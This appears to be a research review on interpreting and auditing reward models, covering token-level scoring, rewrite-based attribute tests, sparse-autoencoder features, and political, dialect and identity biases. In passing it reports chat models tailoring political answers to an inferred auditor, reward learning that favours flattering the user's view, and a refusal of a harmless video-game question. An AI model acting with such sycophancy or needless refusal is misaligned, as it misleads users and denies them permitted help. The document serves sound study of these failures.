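In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from RewardBench's top twenty. They used each model to score every possible one-token response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma about 256,000, including parts of words, emoji and fragments of code.

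Even two models from the same developer produced different rankings. GRM-Gemma2-2B ranked forms of "love" and "wonder" near the top, and violent words and slurs at the bottom. GRM-Llama3.2-3B ranked "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to code fragments, but "homosexuals" received its second-lowest score.

The researchers also compared the models with people, using a website where over 12,000 users had judged which of two things they ranked higher. Across more than 7,000 items, the average Kendall correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. The website's users are not a representative sample, but the gap is very large, and the models' high places on RewardBench did not reveal it.

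Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data. In a search over answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" prompt and a "worst thing ever" prompt. This supports their suspicion, because mentioning the word seems to lower the score whatever the answer means.

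The wording of the question also affected the scores. For "best thing ever", scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. For "worst thing ever", five models were significantly more sensitive to differences among negative words. These comparisons use slopes, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt doesn't affect them. The "worst" scores weren't simply the reverse of the "best" scores, since code fragments scored badly on both prompts and noncommittal answers such as "depends" did well on both. Labellers usually pick the better response rather than the worse one, and Christian and colleagues think this may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses.

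Common words also tended to score higher, in all ten models for the "best" prompt, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for sentiment. The effect then appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst", so the evidence that the models prefer common words is strong only for the "worst" prompt.

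It is unclear how well these one-token results apply to full responses. Reward models learn from complete answers, and most of those are unlike a single word. Context can also change a score greatly. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6, but 9.0 when the word appeared between the double asterisks that mark bold text. Scoring every longer answer is infeasible, since even three tokens allow about $10^{16}$ combinations, and the longer answers that the search found were often ungrammatical. Christian and colleagues did not formally test the framing effect on longer answers. One-token scoring is best used to form hypotheses, which an evaluator can then test in ordinary sentences.

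### Changing one attribute at a time

Testing whether a reward model responds to a particular attribute requires pairs of responses that differ only in that attribute, and such pairs are rare in existing data. If the longer responses in a dataset also contain more facts, and we simply compare long responses with short ones, we will mistake the effect of the facts for an effect of length.

The obvious solution is to have a language model rewrite each response and change one thing, but it usually changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give the example of a film review that starts with a vowel, is full of typos and scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The new version scored −5.6, and the 2-point difference can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

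Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o changed the new version back so that it started with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so the difference between them, which is zero, is a better estimate. For responses $y_i$ that originally have the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i, y_i'') - r(x_i, y_i')\big]$$

where $y_i'$ is the rewrite without the attribute and $y_i''$ is the second rewrite, which restores it. The estimate is right on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute.

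Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, as it should, while the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison moved further from zero. On several leading reward models, the double-rewrite estimate of length's effect was much smaller than the simple comparison's. It also suggested that a reward model designed to remove another's biases had reduced length bias less than it first appeared. The method costs roughly $60 for 25,000 reviews.

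The first assumption also looks weakest for length. A rewriter has to add content to lengthen a response and remove content to shorten it, so the two rewrites probably have different side effects. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a similar pair of instructions for sycophancy. The first is to make a response more agreeable to the user, and the second is to remove the agreeable language.

Edited pairs can also measure how much an edit lowers a reward model's accuracy. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) added small politeness markers to the rejected responses in a test set, and the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

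### Tracing a score to features

Edited pairs only test attributes that somebody has thought of, whereas the network's internal activity can suggest new ones. A typical reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$. A last layer, the reward head, then computes the score $r = w \cdot h + b$. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite them as a few active features:

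$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad h \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training makes the reconstruction as close to $h$ as possible. To label a feature, researchers usually collect passages that activate it strongly and ask a language model what the passages have in common.

If the autoencoder reads the final layer, the score is approximately a sum over features, as Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, sets out:

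$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

Here $d_i$ is the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for feature $i$. A feature with an activity of 3 and a weight $w \cdot d_i$ of 0.4 adds 1.2 to the score. If the autoencoder is at an earlier layer, this sum no longer applies because more layers come between the features and the score. The evaluator has to change a feature and run those layers to see its effect.

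### SARM

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the sum exact by building the reward model out of features. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million text sequences, and discarded the later layers. They then attached a reward head that computes the reward directly from the features, as $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$. With the autoencoder frozen, they trained the head and the remaining language-model layers on Skywork's dataset of 80,000 preference pairs. The largest version of this model, SARM, has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

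GPT-4o labelled the features. One it associated with harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one it associated with ethical considerations has a weight of +0.00071. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety. The scores of safe answers to RewardBench 2's Safety prompts rose clearly, while the scores of all other responses, taken as a group, hardly changed. However, unsafe answers to the same prompts made up at most a fifth of that group, so a rise in their scores could have gone unnoticed.

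The largest SARM, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork scored 71.8, and the difference is within sampling error. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the largest model's score to 68.4, so the learned features help. Measuring how much readability lowers the score would require an ordinary reward model with the same layers and training data.

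### SAFER

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look for safety features in ordinary reward models. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activity. For each feature they computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are its total activity on preferred and rejected responses, and $C$ stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative values for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32.

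They used these features to find the preference pairs with the strongest safety signal, flipped the labels of those pairs, and trained new reward models. These are the 3-billion-parameter model's scores on two parts of RewardBench:

| How the flipped pairs were chosen | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the reward model's scores | 93.2 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
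| By safety features | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

With no flipped labels, the model scored 94.9 for safety and 89.1 for chat. Flipping the labels of about 500 pairs chosen by their features lowered the safety score by 8 points, and flipping ten times as many lowered it by almost 20 without reducing the chat score.

Removing the 4% of pairs with the weakest safety signal raised the larger model's safety score to 96.5 and the smaller model's from 92.3 to 94.2. This benefit is less certain, because with other settings for the method, such as a different layer or number of features, the smaller model scored between 91.8 and 93.9, sometimes below the 92.3 it scored with no pairs removed.

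### From correlation to cause

The retraining experiment shows that the features identify pairs that matter for learning about safety. It doesn't show that the original reward model used those features to compute its scores, because any method that picked the same pairs would have had the same effect.

Changing a feature directly gives better evidence of whether it affects a reward model's score. Shi and colleagues took a feature they associate with refusing harmful requests and multiplied its activity by five. The preferred responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 on 20 chat pairs. So this feature can affect the score, mainly in safety contexts. It improves the ranking only if the rejected responses gain less than the preferred ones, but the researchers report the change in the rejected response's score for only one pair, where it was zero.

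An exact breakdown of a reward model's score doesn't show how the score would change if one part changed. Nadaf split the scores of two reward models into contributions from 64 components, then swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected response. The average Spearman correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its effect when swapped was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one pair, the last layer's feed-forward component contributed 5.6 points to the Skywork score but had almost no effect when swapped, while swapping the first layer's had an effect of 30.

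Early components matter so much partly because everything later depends on them. Nadaf suggests that late ones matter little because parallel parts of the network compensate, but that can't explain the result for the last component, which has only a normalisation step and the reward head after it. Some of the gap may come from how the swap handles responses of different lengths. The test also used only one pair for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations mean little. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same general point about features, that a stronger association need not mean a larger effect from changing the feature.

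### Labels that describe the wrong thing

Even a feature with a real effect can have a misleading label. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activity as it processed 1,000 samples of written reasoning that had earned high rewards in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned low ones. A selected subset of features separated the two groups cleanly and could easily have been labelled as features for good reasoning.

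But 99% of the high-reward samples contained a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Given one sample of each kind, a classifier that used only length, the boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was properly closed could identify the high-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier based on words and phrases was right 83% of the time, without any access to the network. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. Completeness can't be the whole explanation, since removing the answer and formatting cues hardly affected the word-based classifier, but it explains enough that the features can't safely be labelled "good reasoning".

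An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all. The clean separation therefore depended on training the autoencoder and selecting its features on the same samples. Evaluators should test any such separation on new samples.

The labels given to some reward-model features are also doubtful. SARM has a positively weighted feature that GPT-4o linked to calculations and programming, but two of the three published examples end in a boxed answer. One example for the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions. SAFER lists a feature called "harmful or unsafe content" among the signs of unsafe behaviour, although GPT-4o and a human both described it as responding to text about avoiding harm. In one of the feature's example pairs, the rejected response refuses to explain a move in a video game, so the feature may partly reflect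 excessive caution.

An evaluator can test these alternatives with edited pairs. For the calculation feature, they could remove the box from a correct solution, then put a box around a wrong answer, and see which change affects the feature more.

### A shortcut hidden by average accuracy

To find features that respond to formatting, Sun and colleagues made 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text. In each of six reward models, they picked the ten features that were most reliably more active with Markdown. They then switched those features off and tested each model on RM-Bench, where formatting favours the right answer on easy items and the wrong answer on hard ones.

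Switching off the features raised accuracy on hard items by 7.3 points on average and lowered it on easy items by 5.1. Accuracy on normal items, where the formatting matches, fell by 1 point. The overall average rose only from 69.5% to 69.9%, so a reader who saw only that average would have missed both the shortcut and the effect of removing it. The same method restored accuracy on the politeness test to 66.0%.

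Subtracting the average difference in activity between Markdown and plain text left overall accuracy between 47.6% and 59.5%, so separating out the features was important. Sun and colleagues' method replaces the network's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which shifts scores by itself, so an evaluator who uses it should also test the reconstruction with every feature left on.

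Features can also reveal unstable preferences. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that a distinctive set of features activates when an edit reverses a reward model's preference without changing the text's meaning. A classifier trained on the features detected these reversals much better than one trained on the model's raw activations.

A repair developed on one reward model may not work on another. Sun and colleagues took the formatting features they had identified in the Skywork model and switched them off in a Tulu reward model. Accuracy on hard items rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but accuracy on easy items fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. After the change, the Tulu model did better when the wrong answer had the more elaborate formatting, which suggests that the repair had replaced a preference for formatting with a bias against it.

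## Auditing the values and political leanings of reward models

A reward model's preference for Markdown is clearly a fault, because formatting doesn't make a wrong answer right. It is harder to say when a preference for one political position is a fault. An audit of a reward model's values therefore needs a baseline to compare its measurements against, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the audit finds a fault.

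### Procedure and baseline

1. Choose one construct and define it narrowly. "Political lean" might mean the difference in score between left- and right-leaning statements on American policy.
2. Write pairs of statements that differ only in that respect, or take questions from a survey that records who gave which answer. Balance the direction of the wording, so that agreeing with an item is as often a left-wing answer as a right-wing one.
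3. Score every text after the same prompt, since scores on different prompts have no common zero.
4. Compare the scores with a baseline chosen in advance. If left-leaning statements average 1.2, right-leaning ones 0.9, and the standard deviation is 1.5, the effect size is 0.2. With normally distributed scores, a random left-leaning statement would then outscore a random right-leaning one 56% of the time.
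5. Repeat the test with other prompts and with paraphrased statements. If the lean changes direction, the audit has mostly measured the wording.

Suppose 60% of a country supports a carbon tax. If the baseline is neutrality, statements for and against the tax should score the same. If the baseline is the population's view, the statement for the tax should score $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher under the Bradley–Terry model. Accuracy can serve as the baseline for whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, but not for whether the tax is desirable. On the factual question, a neutral reward model would score a falsehood as highly as a fact, and one that matched the population would reproduce the public's mistakes.

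It therefore makes sense to judge factual claims by accuracy and report them separately from value questions. For value questions, the auditor still has to say which population the reward model should match or which positions it should treat equally.

### A left lean with several possible causes

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used neutrality as the baseline. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and similar in style and length, and scored them with three open reward models. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and this preference was stronger in larger models. But the models also differed in training data and method, so size may not be the cause.

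Human preference data could easily contain political opinions, so the researchers also trained new reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, whose pretraining data are public, and four datasets of facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements again scored higher on average.

The lean could come from political content left in the datasets. The researchers found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the lean appeared even though they had removed this content before training. The lean could also come from style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use more negations, for example, a reward model could penalise the negations. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only short word sequences. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of facts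 written by language models, but not on the other three.

The test statements could also explain the lean. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have written better arguments for one side, or the left-leaning statements may contain more accurate claims on some topics. The results by topic only partly fit the second explanation. The three open reward models favoured the left-leaning statement by about 1.37 points on climate change (the general lean plus the topic's own effect), where facts matter a great deal. But they also favoured it by 1.36 on animal rights, which is largely a question of values. On taxation they favoured the right-leaning statement by about 0.13, which is close to zero given the standard errors.

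### Whose survey answers a reward model matches

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used the population as the baseline. For each survey question $q$, a reward model scored every possible answer $c$, and a softmax turned the scores into a distribution of opinions:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle compared these distributions with the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 questions from the Pew Research Center. How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. The ranking of groups by how closely they were matched was more consistent, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.67 between models. The seven reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and poorly matched people with more extreme political views.

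This seems to conflict with the left lean, especially since both studies included UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant. The softmax may be part of the reason because, like the Bradley–Terry probability, it depends on the scale of the scores. A reward model with small score gaps produces nearly even splits, so it will best match the most evenly divided groups, whatever their politics. People with extreme views probably give more lopsided answers, which would explain their poor match. An auditor can check for this by including a baseline that scores all answers equally. If the baseline ranks the groups in a similar order, that order is weak evidence of the real models' opinions.

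Elle also tested whether prompts could make a reward model match a particular group better, for example by telling it to answer as if it were female. Three kinds of prompt had very small effects (effect sizes 0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target group better without any prompt. Developers therefore can't rely on prompts to make these reward models represent different users.

### Dialect and stated identity

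A reward model can also treat people differently because of how they write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench items converted from the mainstream English of white Americans into African American Language (AAL), also called African American English. AAL speakers and linguistics students had checked the conversion rules. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but preferred the reply that revealed the PIN when it was in AAL.

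All 17 models also scored the converted responses lower than the originals, even when the prompt was in African American Language too. Training on such a reward would push a chatbot to answer in mainstream English whatever dialect the user writes in. Whether that is a fault depends on what the users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is a clearer fault, because these users would get worse answers.

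Some of the effect may come from the conversion. Student judges rated a sample of converted text 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs with human-written text in both dialects, six reward models significantly preferred mainstream English and nine significantly preferred African American Language. Those texts aren't a fair test either, because they were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models rarely see in training. A useful control would be to add as many unusual spellings and grammatical changes as the conversion does, using ones that don't belong to any dialect, and see whether accuracy falls as much.

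Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added a statement of identity to the start of a response. They trained a reward model from Llama 2 7B on answers from Reddit's legal advice forum, then compared its scores for copies of the same answer. The copy that began "I am a woman" scored higher than the one that began "I am a man" in 90% of cases, and higher than the copy with no added statement in 99%.

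These percentages measure how consistent the preference is, but not how strong. If two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for the prefix would make the prefixed answer win every time. Kumar and colleagues therefore added prefixes to answers of different quality. Putting "I am a woman" in front of only the worse answer lowered accuracy from 79% to about 61%, so the preference was often strong enough to outweigh the difference in quality.

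Which prefixes the reward models favoured depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit data favoured "woman" over "man" and usually "black" over "white". Those trained on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written responses usually favoured no prefix at all, and "white" over "black". Adding copies of the training pairs with random prefixes greatly reduced the effect of prefixes on accuracy, including for some prefixes that weren't in the added copies.

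### Values inherited from the base model

Kumar and colleagues also measured the preferences of the underlying language models before reward training. Each model had its own pattern, but the patterns became similar after training on the same data. They concluded that most of the bias came from the preference data.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a difference between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma that training did not easily remove. They had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to 54 variants of a question about the best or worst thing in the world. The answers came from a psychology dictionary that lists words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and for communion, such as "love" and "friends". On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than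 the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on negative questions, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just how common the words are. The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave these words, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as a reward, using a weighted version of

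$$\log \pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)$$

The weighting gives almost no influence to words that neither model would ever generate. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" as "the greatest thing ever" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model.

To test whether reward training caused some of the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps and then stayed about the same. In runs with different amounts of data, about 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to overcome the gap. That was not enough for a reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma one. Two released reward models with the same training data still had a large gap after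 more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method is designed to preserve parts of the base model.

Both studies can be right. Reddit answers probably contain a lot of evidence about how people respond to personal statements, whereas few comparisons in any dataset bear on whether freedom is better than love. Where the preference data contain little evidence, the base model's tendencies remain. Fulay and colleagues' truthfulness datasets contained almost nothing about politics, so the lean they found may also come from the base model. An auditor could test whether the Pythia models already assign higher probability to the left-leaning statements before reward training.

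### What carries over from audits of chatbots

A further problem with political audits of chatbots is that the usual prompt isn't neutral, even though it gives no information about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six chat models on 500 partisan survey questions. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, partly because there was less room to move. In a follow-up on the most partisan questions, the models usually classified an unidentified asker as a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75% of the time they predicted that this person wanted the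 Democrats' answer.

A reward model that only outputs a score can't refuse to answer or choose an answer to please the auditor, but its score depends on the prompt as well as the response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows in theory that if raters favour responses that affirm the user's view, the learned reward will too. A conservative answer might then score well when the user sounds conservative and badly when the user sounds progressive. An auditor can distinguish this from a political lean by scoring the same two answers after prompts from a conservative, a progressive and an unidentified user. If the higher-scoring answer changes with the user, the reward model favours agreement. If the same answer always scores higher, the model has a political lean.

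Elle's results suggest that stating an identity in the prompt has little effect on reward models, but the prompts mostly described the persona the model should adopt, not the person asking. A generative reward model is a chat model, so audits of it may have all the problems of chatbot audits.

Unbalanced questions are a problem for both kinds of model. Of the 62 items in the Political Compass Test, Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 as right-wing and 20 as left-wing. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), someone who agreed with everything would score $(36-20)/62$, or 0.26. A reward model that favours "I agree" regardless of the item would get the same result, so each item needs a version with the opposite wording.

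### Whether a lean reaches the trained policy

In theory, a small lean in a reward model can have a large effect on the policy. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a score advantage of 0.1 turns an even split between two responses into 73/27 when the penalty weight is 0.1. A reward model that matches the population therefore doesn't produce a policy that matches it. A 60/40 split in the population corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, which at the same penalty weight leads the policy to take the majority's side 98% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same route from raters' judgements to the policy, but notes that no one has measured the size of the effect in real RLHF systems.

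The best experimental evidence comes from Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*. Their reward is a weighted sum of 89 separately scored behaviours, including how fully a response argues for liberal and for conservative positions. They changed those two weights, used the reward to pick the highest-scoring of several prepared responses to each question, and fine-tuned three language models on the selected responses. Raising the weight on conservative argument made the models' answers more conservative, including on seven groups of topics absent from training, such as abortion and guns. The shifts covered a range comparable to the differences between existing chatbots.

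They also tested a bias that enters through the labels. They flipped a growing share of the labels in comparisons of job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes, then trained five ordinary neural reward models on the altered data. As the share of flipped labels grew, policies fine-tuned on responses selected by these reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often, and the bias spread to film recommendations. Policies fine-tuned using the weighted-sum reward changed little. One of that reward's 89 scores measures whether a response treats men and women differently, but none shows which group benefits, so the reward could hardly learn the stereotype.

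These experiments show that a lean can pass from the reward to the policy and spread to new topics. But the researchers deliberately created the leans and fine-tuned on selected responses instead of running reinforcement learning. How far the leans in released reward models move a policy in ordinary RLHF is still unknown.

A political lean in a finished chatbot doesn't show that its reward model has the same lean, because it may come from another stage of training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that political stances in the training data already correlate strongly with the behaviour of most base models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found that the base model and its pretraining data had persistent effects compared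 with the choice of feedback dataset or alignment method. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), however, concludes that geopolitical bias arises after pretraining. Even a bias that arises then need not come from a reward model. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked Olmo-3-7B through its training and found that supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the measured bias, which kept growing during DPO, a method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

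A developer can isolate the reward model's contribution by training the same starting policy on two versions of the reward, one with the political lean corrected, and comparing what the trained policies write for users of different politics. Auditing the corrected reward model alone is not enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) constructs four cases that have identical rewards and audit results and differ only in the starting policy. The correction improves the trained policy in some cases and worsens it in others.
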